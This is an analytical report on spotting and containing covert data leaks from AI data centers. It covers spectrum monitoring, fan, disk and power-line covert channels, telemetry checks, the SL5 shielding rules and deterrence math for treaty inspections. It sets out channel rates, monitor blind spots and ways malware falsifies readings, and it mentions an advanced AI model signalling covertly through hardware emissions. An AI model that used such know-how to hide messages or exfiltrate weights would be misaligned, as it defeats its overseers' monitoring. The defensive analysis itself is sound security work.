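By CRFS's figures, a single receiver scanning the full range is certain to intercept only transmissions that last about a tenth of a second or longer. This includes a phone call or a live microphone, but not a short burst. The formula for repeated bursts also fails if the interval between them is a whole multiple of the scan time. Bursts sent exactly once a second would always fall at the same point in a 0.1-second scan, so the receiver would catch either all of them or none. Varying the scan order avoids this.

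Permanent monitoring is much better suited to catching the theft of a model by radio than the theft of an encryption key, because a model takes far more bursts to send. At 1 megabit per second, a 10-millisecond burst carries 10,000 bits, enough for 39 keys of 256 bits each. With a 10 percent chance of detecting each burst, the scan would miss a thief who needed only one burst nine times out of ten. Sending a 70-billion-parameter model compressed to 80 billion bits would take 8 million such bursts, and the chance of missing them all is practically zero.

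A faster scanner helps to catch bursts that last longer than its time on each frequency, but not pulses much shorter than that. Berkeley Nucleonics argues that scanning speed makes no difference, because a receiver that returns twice as often spends half as long on each frequency, but this holds only for the short pulses. In one of the company's examples, a receiver scans 40 GHz every 0.1 seconds in steps of 1 MHz, and takes 28.6 seconds on average to catch a one-microsecond pulse sent a thousand times a second. If the receiver covered 100 MHz at each step, the same calculation would give about 0.4 seconds. For longer bursts, where speed does matter, Nguyen and Laird's article mentions a commercial analyzer that scans 20 GHz in 20 milliseconds, which would catch about half of all 10-millisecond bursts in that range.

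Wireless intrusion detection systems face the same problem over a much smaller range of frequencies. Nguyen and colleagues say that the sensors typically spend between 0.1 and 1 second on each channel. A single radio rotating through 36 Wi-Fi channels has about a 3 percent chance of catching a 10-millisecond burst on one of them, whether it spends 0.1 seconds or 1 second on each. Ordinary Wi-Fi devices transmit so often that this hardly matters for finding a forgotten phone.

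A receiver that stays on one slice of the spectrum and analyzes every sample doesn't risk being tuned elsewhere when a burst occurs in that slice. With 2,048 samples per transform, Berkeley Nucleonics' receiver correctly measures any sufficiently strong burst in its slice that lasts at least 33 microseconds. Covering 40 GHz this way in 100 MHz slices would take 400 receivers within range of every rack. Nguyen and colleagues consider constant coverage of every frequency impractical, and real-time analysis of the resulting terabytes per second computationally impossible. A more realistic arrangement would keep some receivers on the bands that phones and cheap transmitters use and have others scan the rest.

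A monitoring system can also detect a burst without reporting it. To limit false alarms, an operator can require three detections in five looks before the system raises an alert. Berkeley Nucleonics notes that this rule discards every transmitter that appears fewer than three times, including those that send only a single burst, which permanent monitoring is meant to catch.

### Government orders and programs

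Permanent wireless monitoring is older than current marketing suggests. A Defense Department policy of June 2006 called for constant monitoring for wireless breaches, according to Route Fifty's *Army awards wireless security contract* (2007). The Army then ordered more than 1,500 sensors to protect its local networks.

The department's interest widened after Jack Teixeira, a member of the Air National Guard, leaked classified documents online. DefenseScoop's *Sec. Austin issues new guidance to streamline Pentagon’s protection of classified information* reports that Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin signed a memo on June 30, 2023, with 14 directives on protecting classified information. One directive called for "appropriate electronic device detection systems and mitigation measures" for two kinds of secure room, sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs) and special access program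 facilities (SAPFs) (PBS, *Pentagon plans to protect classified information with tighter controls after documents leak*).

Vendors have described the order as stricter than it seems to have been. A Bastille sales page says it "mandates" that all defense organizations install detection systems by September 30, 2024. Walkenhorst's article says that they had to "program for" such systems by that date, and DefenseScoop also reports that they had to create programs. In Pentagon budgeting, "program for" means to plan funding, which can happen well before anybody installs a system. Walkenhorst described these capabilities as "largely new" and said they would take funding and time.

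Purchasing notices from 2026 fit the looser reading. In June, twenty months after the deadline, the Defense Information Systems Agency was still researching which complete systems it could buy, according to *Wireless Intrusion Detection Systems (WIDS) RFI* (2026). GovContractFinder's *Wireless Intrusion Detection System* (2026) records that Hill Air Force Base in Utah announced the same month that it would buy detectors specifically to comply with the order. US Central Command was further along. *PRISM Wireless Intrusion Detection System (WIDS)/ IPMS* lists 112 sensors and 192 hours of installation and testing for its site in Tampa, Florida. These notices don't show how many secure rooms now have detectors. The order doesn't require monitoring of the whole spectrum, and Hill's notice covers only the detection of unauthorized personal electronics.

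Agencies are buying and developing broader systems too. In November 2024 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency asked for bids on an in-place monitoring system for its new St. Louis site, according to SAM Daily's *RF Spectrum In Place Monitoring System (IPMS)* (2024). Only bidders with a top-level clearance could read the specifications. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, hired Epiq Solutions to build a sensor network to detect wireless threats, as Defense Advancement's *RF Sensor and Spectrum Monitoring System for US Government* reports. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) is developing a system for government facilities that combines high-performance sensors with machine learning. PNNL says the system can quickly detect and assess anomalies, but gives no detection rates.

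PNNL is also a testing partner in the most relevant public research program. IARPA's *Securing Compartmented Information with Smart Radio Systems* describes an effort by the US intelligence community's research agency to detect suspicious signals automatically. The program's three phases cover, in order, signals designed to be hard to detect, ordinary signals that somebody has altered or imitated, and unintended emissions from electronics. Nguyen and colleagues describe two test laboratories, one on each US coast, that contain a working network and ordinary office equipment. Test staff secretly introduce signals, and the developers have to find them.

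This is a much better test than a vendor's demonstration, because the developers don't choose the signals. The program reached its third phase, for which Expedition Technology received $4.8 million over 12 months, according to Intelligence Community News' *Expedition Technology earns Phase 3 IARPA SCISRS contract*. Virginia Tech was still working on the program with Northrop Grumman in December 2024 (Virginia Tech, 2024). IARPA's program page gives no detection or false-alarm rates. Even good results would need to be repeated in a data hall, because the laboratories imitate offices.

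### Marketing to data centers

Bastille now sells the same approach to companies that run AI data centers. It advertises that it detects threats including phones, rogue Wi-Fi access points, Bluetooth devices and malicious USB hardware. One listed device, the Rubber Ducky, is a USB stick that types commands into a computer. Its standard model has no radio, so a radio receiver cannot detect it.

Bastille (2025) advertises monitoring for government and classified data centers that covers 100 MHz to 6 GHz, and up to 7.125 GHz for Wi-Fi. This range covers most consumer devices and is easier to monitor than 40 GHz, but it leaves out the 60 GHz Wi-Fi band, which Nguyen and colleagues list among the bands that systems meeting Defense Department policy can monitor. The company also says monitoring can reveal failing shielding between inspections. This is a sensible use, because a phone signal that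 suddenly appears inside a shielded room is suspicious whether it came through a gap or from a phone in the room.

Bastille points to a Common Criteria validation, a formal evaluation of a product's security functions, but this doesn't measure how many hidden transmitters a system finds in a running data hall or how accurately it locates them. Neither Bastille's nor CRFS's marketing cites an independent test that does. A buyer could run one fairly cheaply by having an outside team hide transmitters of known power in different racks, without telling the monitoring staff when or where.

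### Devices and leaks that radio monitoring misses

Permanent receivers, like a sweep team's, miss recorders and wired taps. They might have detected a passive device such as the Great Seal bug, but only while the radio beam that powered it was on and at a frequency they covered.

Detecting sound and light requires different sensors, such as microphones and light detectors. Slow magnetic fields vary at frequencies far below Bastille's 100 MHz limit. Bubley describes in-place systems that reach down to 100 Hz, but a receiver in the ceiling could still miss a field that a device beside the server picks up easily. Close to a small source, a magnetic field weakens with the cube of the distance, so it is one twenty-seventh as strong at 3 meters as at 1 meter.

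The US government treats unintended emissions under a separate discipline, TEMPEST, which includes both measuring what escapes from equipment and shielding the equipment. Nguyen and colleagues mention oscilloscopes for detecting voltages, transducers for sound, and various antennas and radios for other emissions. Because possible emissions vary so widely, they write, organizations often deploy this equipment only when they already suspect a specific leak.

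## The case for watching the machines' own fans, drives and power

Malware can signal by varying a server's fans, drives or power draw. The signal is strongest at the server, which already measures most of these, and weakens before it reaches a receiver in the ceiling. Advocates of host telemetry therefore want to look for it in the server's own measurements.

Most of the covert channels in this section come from Mordechai Guri and his colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel. In *COVID-bit*, Guri (2022) measured how quickly one such signal fades with distance. His program varied a processor's load so that the power supply radiated at frequencies up to 60 kHz. The signal from one workstation was 50 dB above the noise beside the case but only 7 dB above it 2 meters away, a roughly 20,000-fold drop in power.

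### Fans

Malware can send data by switching a fan between two speeds, which changes its sound. A fan's main tone, in hertz, is

f = nR / 60

where n is the number of blades and R is the speed in revolutions per minute (rpm). A seven-blade fan hums at about 117 Hz at 1,000 rpm and 187 Hz at 1,600 rpm. It also becomes louder, because the power of the sound grows with roughly the fifth power of the speed. Going from 1,000 to 1,600 rpm makes it about ten times as strong.

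In *Fansmitter*, Guri, Solewicz and colleagues (2016) used fan noise to send data from an ordinary desktop computer to a phone in the same room. They reached 15 bits per minute at 1 meter and 10 at 8 meters. At those rates, a 256-bit encryption key takes 17 to 26 minutes to send, not counting the extra bits that help the phone find the start of each block. They tested it in a laboratory with seven workstations and an air conditioner, which is much quieter than a data hall.

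The noise that would hamper the phone wouldn't affect the fan's own speed reading. Most modern processor and chassis fans have one wire that carries this reading and another that carries commands. The fastest test switched between 4,000 and 4,250 rpm, a change of about 6 percent, which should be easy to see in a log. But Guri and colleagues doubt that software on the infected computer would catch it, because malware with deep enough access can hide from monitoring programs. They also expect microphones that listen for suspicious fan noise to raise false alarms. They mention water cooling as a solution but consider it impractical on a large scale. Many new AI servers use liquid cooling, although some keep fans for other components.

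A thief can also use radar to read a fan's speed without listening to it. In *SpiralSpy*, Li, Chen and colleagues aimed a 24 GHz radar, which cost less than $100 to make, at computers and worked out the fan speeds from the reflections. Their malware sent data through the fan speeds at 2 bits per second with one fan and 6 with three, at distances of up to 8 meters. The attack also worked through a wall 20 centimeters thick, with the radar 70 centimeters from the computer. They tested 71 devices, mostly graphics cards, processor coolers and small connected gadgets, but did not test a hall with hundreds of fans in the radar's view.

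SpiralSpy is harder to see in telemetry than Fansmitter because it sends data by changing the fan's speed by only 1 percent of its maximum. A typical computer fan sends two electrical pulses per turn. If its maximum is 4,800 rpm, it sends 80 pulses per second at half speed and 81.6 when the malware raises the speed by 1 percent of the maximum. Each bit lasts half a second, so a controller that counts pulses would get about 40 at the lower speed and 40 or 41 at the higher one. To tell the two speeds apart, it would have to time the gap between pulses, which shrinks from 12.5 to about 12.25 milliseconds.

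The beginning and end of each SpiralSpy message are far more conspicuous, because the malware marks them with large swings in fan speed. In Li and colleagues' tests, these swings took about 21 seconds at the start and 13 seconds at the end. They let the radar distinguish a message from ordinary fan control, and a defender reading the fan's log could use them too. They also take up much of a short transmission. Sending a 42-bit password with one fan took a minute, only 21 seconds of which was data.

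Li and colleagues report that three antivirus programs raised no alarm. They think even a purpose-built detector would be inadequate, because legitimate programs also adjust fan speeds. That worry is reasonable for a gaming computer, whose owner may have installed several such programs, but a data center operator decides which software may control the fans and can treat a command from anything else as suspicious.

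### Drives and storage cables

A hard disk stores data on spinning platters, and an arm moves across them to read it. In *DiskFiltration* (2016), Guri, Solewicz and colleagues had a program move the arm back and forth to send a one and leave it still to send a zero. A phone could pick up the noise from up to 2 meters away. In quiet places the rate reached 180 bits per minute, enough to send an encryption key in about a minute and a half.

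The best evidence against this malware would be a log of the time and disk location of every request. Ordinary programs tend to read a file from start to finish, and computers keep recently used data in memory, so the arm seldom jumps repeatedly between distant tracks. Guri and colleagues found that most applications made only short bursts of noise. They suggest using software to look for suspicious arm movements, but warn that malware in the core of the operating system could evade it and that malicious disk activity may not be easy to tell from legitimate use. A busy database can also make the arm jump around.

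Replacing hard disks with solid-state drives ends this leak, because solid-state drives have no moving parts and are almost silent, but storage cables can still leak data. *SATAn* (Guri, 2022) used solid-state drives attached by SATA, a common type of storage cable that gives off radio waves near 6 GHz when data passes through it. A program sent one bit per second by alternating bursts of reading or writing with pauses. With the best of three computers, the receiver got 1 percent of bits wrong at 30 centimeters, 5 percent at 90 and 15 percent at 120. Signals from the other two were usable only up to about 30 centimeters. Many newer servers attach their drives in other ways, so these ranges may not apply to them.

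SATAn is the only channel here whose author compared telemetry from the malware with telemetry from normal use. Guri recorded disk operations per second and the share of time the disk was busy, first while the malware was transmitting and then while someone browsed in Google Chrome. The transmitter's pattern stood out clearly. But he warns that detection depends heavily on the program involved and is very difficult on a running system, because a detector can't easily distinguish legitimate operations from malicious ones.

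The comparison is encouraging but weak evidence for a data center. It covers one transmitter and one ordinary program, and gives no false-alarm rate. Web browsing is also easy to distinguish from a transmitter because it uses the disk lightly and irregularly. A training job reads batches of data and saves copies of the model at regular intervals, so its disk activity looks more like a transmitter's. Malware can also run inside a trusted program, as Guri showed with Chrome itself, so a detector can't ignore activity just because it comes from a familiar program.

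Even so, the disk log is more useful than the radio signal. Guri expects an outside receiver to have a low detection rate and many false alarms, because every read and write produces similar emissions. The operating system records which program requested the data, so an operator can check whether that program needed it.

### Power draw

The fastest of these channels uses the processor. In *PowerHammer*, Guri, Zadov and colleagues (2018) switched processor cores between work and rest thousands of times a second, which made the current in the power cable fluctuate at 5 to 24 kHz. A clamp around the uncut cable picked up the fluctuations. A desktop computer sent 1,000 bits per second without errors. A server sent 100 bits per second without errors and 200 with about 1 percent of the bits wrong, but at 500 more than a quarter were wrong.

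Noise from other equipment mattered much more than distance, since the current weakens by only about 10 dB per kilometer of cable. At the building's electrical panel, where the currents of many devices mix, the desktop's error-free rate dropped to 3 bits per second, and at 10 bits per second about 4 percent of the bits were wrong. A defender who measures each server's cable likewise picks up less noise than one who measures only at the panel.

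Guri and colleagues suggest defending against PowerHammer with the same kind of clamp, but say that finding a hidden transmission in a noisy spectrum is hard and may be unreliable. They also expect monitoring software on the computer to raise many false alarms, because many legitimate programs vary the processor's load, and to slow the machine severely if it watches every instruction.

In *Data Exfiltration from Network-Isolated Virtual Computing Systems with Infrastructure Mediated Power Analysis*, Wolf, Larson and Thornton (2026) tested a setup more like a data center, an isolated rack with several servers, at Southern Methodist University in Texas. One server ran a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares real hardware with others, and a script switched it between idle and full load once a second. The researchers measured voltage noise at a nearby outlet on the same circuit as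 the rack. A peak between 30 and 35 kHz appeared when the virtual machine was idle and vanished when it was busy, so they could read one bit per second.

They then added artificial noise to the recordings. Their software still identified more than 95 percent of the states correctly at an SNR of −8 dB when it analyzed about 1.3 seconds of signal at a time. When it analyzed only about 20 milliseconds at a time, its accuracy started to fall once the SNR dropped to about +20 dB. A defender can also gain sensitivity by analyzing longer stretches of signal, provided each symbol lasts long enough.

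Wolf and colleagues call their conditions "somewhat ideal". Their artificial noise was random and evenly spread across frequencies, whereas noise from other busy servers would have patterns. They had done only preliminary tests with other virtual machines running. The experiment shows that one virtual machine can affect the power line of a whole rack, but not that anyone could read the signal in a working data hall.

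### How often to take a reading

Telemetry can show a pattern only if the readings are frequent enough. A symbol is the shortest stretch of signal that carries data, such as four seconds at one fan speed. The Nyquist rule requires more than two readings per full cycle of a signal. A signal that alternates between two states has two symbols per cycle, so the theoretical minimum is just over one reading per symbol. Two per symbol is a more practical minimum, because fans take time to change speed and some readings will fall in the middle of a change. A monitor that polls every 10 seconds therefore can't resolve symbols much shorter than 20 seconds.

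The table applies this to the tests above. Detecting PowerHammer requires much faster readings than its symbol length suggests, because it encodes ones and zeros as different frequencies, up to 24 kHz, and a monitor has to resolve those frequencies.

| Channel | Length of one symbol | What to measure | Longest practical interval between readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fansmitter, slowest test | 20 s | Fan speed | 10 s |
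| Fansmitter, fastest test | 4 s | Fan speed | 2 s |
| SATAn | 1 s | Disk operations | 0.5 s |
| Wolf and colleagues | 1 s | Processor load or server power | 0.5 s |
| SpiralSpy | 0.5 s | Fan speed | 0.25 s |
| DiskFiltration, fastest test | 0.33 s | Disk operations | 0.17 s |
| PowerHammer, desktop | 0.001 s | Current in the power cable | 0.00002 s |

The virtual machine in Texas shows how much easier it can be to measure at the source. Wolf and colleagues were looking for a side effect on the power line at frequencies up to 35 kHz, so they needed at least 70,000 readings per second. Inside the server, two readings of processor load per second would have shown the switching directly.

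Readings taken too infrequently to recover a message may still show that something is wrong. If a monitor checks a fan every 10 seconds while malware changes the fan's speed every 4 seconds, the sequence of readings will look jumbled. But over an hour the monitor will collect 360 readings, and a spread of about 250 rpm while the temperature stays steady is enough to justify a closer look.

Power readings hide fast changes more thoroughly, because a meter usually reports an average. If the load rises and falls smoothly f times per second and the meter averages over W seconds, the fraction of the swing that remains in the reading is at most

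1 / (πfW)

Averaging over one second reduces a 10 kHz signal to about one part in 31,000. A 100-watt swing would leave a ripple of about 3 milliwatts, far too small for an ordinary meter to detect. One-second power readings would therefore miss PowerHammer's data altogether. They might still show that the processor was working harder than its assigned job required, since cores busy half the time draw more power than idle ones.

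### Finding a pattern in the log

The simplest detector is a threshold on how far or how often a reading changes. Li and colleagues say that operating systems usually adjust fan speed at fixed intervals of 5 seconds to a minute. An operator could flag any fan whose speed changes more often than its controller should allow. With fast enough readings, this rule would catch SpiralSpy's half-second symbols and Fansmitter's four-second ones, but not Fansmitter's 20-second symbols. A threshold on the size of the change works less well against SpiralSpy, because the changes that carry its data are a tenth of the normal error in fan control, which Li and colleagues put at around 10 percent.

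A better test looks for regular timing. Malware that sends fixed-length symbols can change the fan's speed only at the boundary between two symbols, so the gaps between changes are whole multiples of the symbol length. Suppose the log shows n changes at times t₁ to tₙ. For each possible symbol length T, a program can calculate

R = |Σ exp(2πi tⱼ / T)| / n

This is equivalent to marking each change on a clock face whose hand goes around once every T seconds. If the changes occur in step with the hand, the marks bunch together and R is close to 1. Marks for unrelated changes spread around the face, giving an R of about 1/√n. A random 256-bit key produces about 128 changes, so R would be near 1 for the right symbol length and about 0.09 for unrelated times.

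An ordinary fan controller also acts at regular intervals, and so does the monitor that polls it. The operator has to exclude both intervals, or the test will flag every server. Malware with irregular timing would also weaken the result.

Another regularity helps the receiver synchronize. In Fansmitter, the receiver is a phone, and every block of 16 symbols starts with the same four. If a program compares the log with a copy shifted by one block, those four symbols line up and the other 12 match only by chance, so the correlation is about 4/16, or 0.25. For a 256-bit key sent in 22 blocks, chance alone would typically give about 0.05. SATAn and DiskFiltration use similar opening patterns. The program doesn't have to know the pattern in advance, but it does have to try many block lengths, which raises the risk of a false match.

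Fan speed should also have a cause. An operator can use past data to predict it from temperature and load:

predicted speed = a + b × temperature + c × load

where a, b and c are numbers fitted to that model of server. The program then examines the difference between the predicted and actual speeds. If the prediction is normally within 50 rpm, an unexplained jump of 250 rpm is five times the usual error. A SpiralSpy change of 48 rpm would be lost in the normal scatter, though its large opening and closing swings would not.

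This comparison also has to include the work the server is supposed to be doing. Malware could heat the processor and let the normal controller speed up the fan, so the fan speed would match the temperature. The operator would then need to find out why the processor was busy. A data center's job scheduler records which task each server should be running, so the operator can compare the load with that task as well as the fan speed with the load.

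Learned anomaly models can handle many such relationships at once, without a hand-written rule for every channel. A common design is a neural network trained to compress and reconstruct normal telemetry. When fan speed, temperature and power no longer fit together in the usual way, the network reconstructs them poorly, and the size of the error serves as an anomaly score. But if malware is already transmitting during the training period, the model may learn its pattern as normal, just as a radio baseline can include a bug. A new type of job can also look abnormal until the model learns it.

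The covert-channel papers are a poor guide to how well this monitoring would work, because they describe building transmitters and cover detection only briefly, without measuring detection and false-alarm rates for telemetry. Their pessimistic conclusions about detection are also based largely on desktop computers, where people open programs unpredictably. Servers of the same model running scheduled jobs should be easier to predict.

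In the NIST draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) warn that the scale and speed of AI data centers make it very difficult to detect anomalies in real time. Hardware fails daily and sometimes hourly, so an odd fan reading will often mean a worn bearing. Technicians would want to know about the bearing anyway, so such a false alarm is less wasteful than most. But even a low error rate per server can produce a lot of alarms across thousands of machines.

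### When malware falsifies the readings

All of this assumes that the readings are accurate. The most serious objection to host telemetry is that the attacker already controls the machine that produces the readings. Malware that controls the operating system could report a steady fan speed while varying the real one.

The usual reply is to collect the readings without going through the server's operating system. Most servers have a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that lets administrators monitor and restart the machine remotely. Guo and Tomlinson explain that it runs independently of the operating system, connects to a separate management network, and collects temperature, power draw and fan speed. Malware confined to the operating system can't alter those readings on their way to the operator.

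Malware can sometimes reach the BMC as well. Guo and Tomlinson list weaknesses including leaked credentials and insecure interfaces that allow full remote access. A compromised BMC is worse in some ways than a compromised operating system, because it can change the server's startup settings and malicious firmware can survive a complete reinstallation. An operator who relies on BMC readings therefore has to protect the management network and check the firmware. The BMC also has to supply readings quickly enough for the channel in question, since a more trustworthy path doesn't remove the sampling limit.

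Meters outside the server are harder to falsify. In COVID-bit, Guri describes external receivers as trusted because they operate outside the compromised system, and the same reasoning applies to a power meter. But a rack meter gives only a total. PowerHammer, by Guri and colleagues, reports fluctuations of at most 19 milliamps for different core counts. A rack drawing 40 kilowatts at 230 volts takes about 174 amps, so the meter would have to detect a change of about one part in 9,000, and it still couldn't identify the server.

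A clamp on each server's cable would do better, especially with a filter that removes the 50 or 60 Hz supply current. The PowerHammer experiment used only an inexpensive clamp and a laptop's audio input, which took 48,000 readings per second. At two bytes per reading, that is about 8.3 gigabytes per cable per day. A small processor beside the clamp could analyze the readings and send only alerts, so the company wouldn't have to store every reading.

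A vibration sensor on the case could also detect a fan's rotation without using the server's electronics. Another option is the SpiralSpy radar, which identified fan speeds with better than 99 percent accuracy at 8 meters. Li and colleagues read no more than three fans at once, so monitoring a full row of servers by radar would be much harder.

These sources are most useful in combination. If the operating system reports a steady fan speed and a vibration sensor shows the speed alternating, the disagreement is stronger evidence of tampering than either reading alone. To stay hidden, malware would have to falsify every source consistently, including some it can't reach. An operator could move a few outside sensors between servers at random instead of equipping every server. This would make falsifying telemetry risky for the attacker, although a sensor might take a long time to reach a compromised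 machine.

### The power swings of AI training

During large training runs, thousands of accelerators (the chips that do most of the calculation) work on each step together and then exchange results. They tend to draw more power while calculating and less while waiting, so the power use of whole racks rises and falls together. These swings could hide a covert channel or make it easier to find, depending on where the defender measures.

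Power swings from training jobs would mostly hide a covert signal at the rack meter. A training step can last around a second, about as long as one symbol in SATAn or in the virtual machine experiment. The combined swing of many accelerators would be far larger than one server's signal, so a simple search for regular switching would find the training job instead. The same swings would make the signal harder for a thief listening at the rack to read. Wolf and colleagues had no such load on their rack.

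PowerHammer transmits at thousands of cycles per second, so slow swings in power draw wouldn't mask its signal directly, but a busy processor might disrupt it. Guri and colleagues found that heavy calculation on the same computer greatly increased the error rate. Guri found no such effect on a 12-core workstation in the COVID-bit tests, because the machine had spare cores. Accelerators do most of the computation in training, so a training server may also have processor cores free for malware.

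With a meter on each server, synchronized training becomes an advantage. Servers doing the same work should draw nearly the same power at the same moment. If s is the swing they share, m is the malware's signal and e is the random variation of server i, its power is

xᵢ = s + m + eᵢ

The operator can subtract the average reading of the other servers from one server's reading. That average contains the swing shared by all the servers but not the malware's signal, so subtracting it removes the swing, however large, and leaves the signal plus some random variation. With 100 other servers, the random variation in their average is only a tenth of that in a single server, so the subtraction adds little noise.

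The subtraction works only if the readings come from the same instant. If power rises by 500 watts in a tenth of a second and two servers' clocks differ by 10 milliseconds, the result is off by 50 watts. An operator who records how long each step of a training job takes might also notice a delay when malware takes processor time from the job, because the other servers often have to wait for the slowest one before starting the next step.

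None of the covert-channel experiments above involved AI training, so the case for comparing servers rests on reasoning alone. It is weakest for servers that answer users' requests, because their loads rise and fall separately. The comparison also fails if malware makes every server in the group transmit the same signal at once, because subtracting the shared swing would also remove the signal.

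## The case for containing leakage first and detecting second

A sweep can miss a bug that isn't transmitting, a scanning receiver can miss a short transmission, and malware can falsify a server's own readings. Some security planners conclude that detection is too uncertain to be the main defense. They would first limit what can escape, because a metal wall weakens a radio signal whether or not anyone has noticed it, and use detection as a supplement.

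The most demanding version of this approach is to construct the building to block leaks. MIRI has proposed a cheaper version, which accepts a small leak and relies on the fear of getting caught to keep it small.

### Building the leak out

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which a non-profit task force published as a first draft in March 2026, takes the demanding approach. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion, a hundred times the budget Brass-Gershovich and colleagues assume at their fourth security level.

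Under the standard, any machine with network access to the model weights or other protected information must be in a "Red Zone", a room built to an adapted version of the rules for American intelligence facilities. Its walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier with radio shielding and sound insulation, and it normally has no windows. Dedicated power conditioning keeps information from leaking out through the power line. All equipment is wired, and staff may not bring in wireless devices.

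Several of these rules would weaken the covert channels that malware can create. Sound insulation muffles fans and disk drives, and power conditioning reduces fluctuations on the supply cable. The ban on wireless devices may help as much as either, because many of the published experiments used a phone in the same room to receive the signal.

Racks that process the most sensitive models also need their own shielding. The standard calls for 100 dB of attenuation from 1 kHz to 10 GHz, which lets through one ten-billionth of the signal's power. One reason it gives is that an advanced AI model might learn to communicate covertly by varying the hardware's emissions.

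A purpose-built transmitter can still get data out of a rack with 100 dB of shielding. Suppose an implant inside the rack transmits 0.1 watts, roughly as much as a Wi-Fi device, at 2.4 GHz. One meter outside the rack, the signal would be about 26 dB below the noise floor of an ordinary receiver. By the Shannon–Hartley formula, a 20 MHz channel could still carry up to 72 kilobits per second at that level, or about 720 bits per second at 10 meters. If the walls of the room removed another 40 dB, the limit at 10 meters would be 0.07 bits per second, and sending an encryption key would take about an hour. The room's shielding and the ban on transmitters therefore matter even when the rack meets its specification. Accidental emissions from a server normally start out much weaker than the implant's signal.

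Shielding is least effective against slow magnetic fields, some of which fall below the standard's lower limit of 1 kHz. MIRI cites the ODINI experiment, in which malware sent 40 bits per second through a metal enclosure to a receiver 1.5 meters away. At that rate, sending an encryption key would take about six seconds, while sending a 70-billion-parameter model at one byte per parameter would take more than 400 years. A shielded rack could therefore protect the model's weights but still leak the key that decrypts them.

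At radio frequencies, the metal itself is rarely the weak point. MIRI calculates that a millimeter of steel is about 140 skin depths thick at 800 MHz. Each skin depth absorbs roughly 9 dB, for a total of more than 1,200 dB, so nearly all the leakage escapes through seams, vents and cable openings. An AI rack needs large openings for air, power, coolant and optical fiber. Some existing enclosures have reached 100 dB of attenuation between 100 MHz and 10 GHz, but MIRI expects this to be complicated to match around AI racks. The *SL5 Standard* lists the required attenuation as an open question, and the final figure may be below 100 dB.

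Power filters have a similar gap. They must pass the supply's 50 or 60 Hz, and MIRI notes that commercial TEMPEST filters usually also pass some frequencies in the kilohertz range. PowerHammer used frequencies in that range, from 5 to 24 kHz. If a filter passes 10 kHz of bandwidth and the signal is as strong as the noise, each cable could carry up to 10 kilobits per second. Eight racks with a total of 64 power cables could leak 640 kilobits per second, or over 4 megabits per second if the signal were 20 dB above the noise. A company that buys good filters therefore still has to find out which frequencies they pass.

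### Sweeps and radio monitoring in the new standards

None of the 43 controls in the *SL5 Standard* requires a TSCM survey or radio spectrum monitoring. The standard adds guidance to NIST's catalogue of safeguards, where the control on sweeps, RA-6, is in the risk assessment family, but all 43 controls come from ten other families. The closest ones call for physically inspecting critical hardware, before first use and periodically afterwards, and testing whether data can get out. The building rules also require intrusion sensors, but those detect people.

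This omission is weaker evidence against sweeps than it may seem. The draft covers only measures that companies must plan years ahead, such as buildings and chips, and a company can hire a sweep team far faster than it can build a shielded hall. The draft also says that most controls from existing high-security baselines will apply. But NIST leaves RA-6 out of its own baselines, so a company can't assume that a later version will include sweeps.

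The draft is more explicit about its priorities when it discusses the network. Its physical cap on outbound data is meant to protect the weights "even if attempts go undetected". It also recommends monitoring, but relies on the cap if monitoring fails. Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted drives. The company has to guard those drives, because neither the cap nor a radio receiver would stop someone from walking out with one.

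In NIST's draft SP 800-239, published in July 2026, Guo and Tomlinson cover the computing environment, meaning access, management, computation and data storage. They leave the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling controls, the supply chain and personnel to a "correlative initiative". The public could comment on the draft until September 25.

That division splits a covert channel in two. Malware that varies a fan's speed belongs to the computing environment, while the wall the sound passes through belongs to the building. The published draft covers server telemetry, and the other effort would presumably cover shielding and sweeps. Somebody will have to check that the two documents fit together.

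The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compared widely used security standards with the needs of AI training clusters. It found that, outside classified settings, data center standards rarely recommend sufficient controls on emissions. It also warned that monitoring methods from ordinary corporate computing may not handle the volume of data in an AI cluster, which supports putting containment first. As an interim measure, it recommended starting from a proven baseline, such as NIST's high-impact baseline, and adding to it.

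IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on input from 21 experts, argues that building security features in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding them later, and is sometimes the only option. It also says that AI hardware is probably poorly defended against side channels, and that secret chip designs make this hard for independent researchers to study. A company that doesn't know what its chips emit therefore has more reason to shield everything.

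The leading companies are far from the fifth level. People interviewed by the Financial Times put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 of RAND's five (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Anthropic objected that RAND made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But in an August risk report, the company described sophisticated insiders and certain state attacks as out of scope for its current safeguards.

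### Capping the leak and deterring the cheat

MIRI's May 2026 proposal concerns a future international agreement on AI, in which a country or company promises not to run certain computations in its data center. Inspectors install monitors on the data center's network cables to check. The owner might try to bypass them by sending data over radio, sound, power lines or coolant pipes.

The proposal assumes that the owner is what cryptographers call a covert adversary. According to *Verifiable Privacy-Preserving Computing* (2023), such a party may cheat in any way a fully malicious one could, but the honest parties need only catch it with a given probability. The risk of a penalty is supposed to deter cheating. Aumann and Lindell introduced the idea for parties that can't risk being caught, according to *SoK* (2019), a survey of game theory in cryptocurrency security.

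A simple model shows how large the penalty has to be. *ECO/CPO-DAG* (2026), a paper on dishonest reporting in supply chains, considers a party that gains g if it cheats successfully and pays a penalty S if caught. If p is the probability of detection, cheating has an expected value of

(1 − p)g − pS

This is negative, and cheating doesn't pay, when

S > g(1 − p)/p

To deter cheating, the penalty must be more than nine times the gain if the chance of detection is 10 percent, but it only has to exceed the gain if the chance is 50 percent. Losing an international agreement, and perhaps provoking rivals to race ahead, could harm a government far more than a few hidden computations would help it, so fairly unreliable detection might be enough.

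MIRI thinks this reverses the usual disadvantage of defenders. In ordinary cybersecurity, an attacker needs to succeed only once, so the defender has to stop every attempt. Here the cheat has to avoid every sensor and inspection for as long as the cheating lasts, while the inspectors need to catch it only once and can keep adding ways to do so. Suppose four separate checks each have a 30 percent chance of detecting a violation. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 percent, though checks that share a weakness add less. At 76 percent, the penalty needs to be only about a third of the gain to deter cheating, compared with 2.3 times the gain for a single check.

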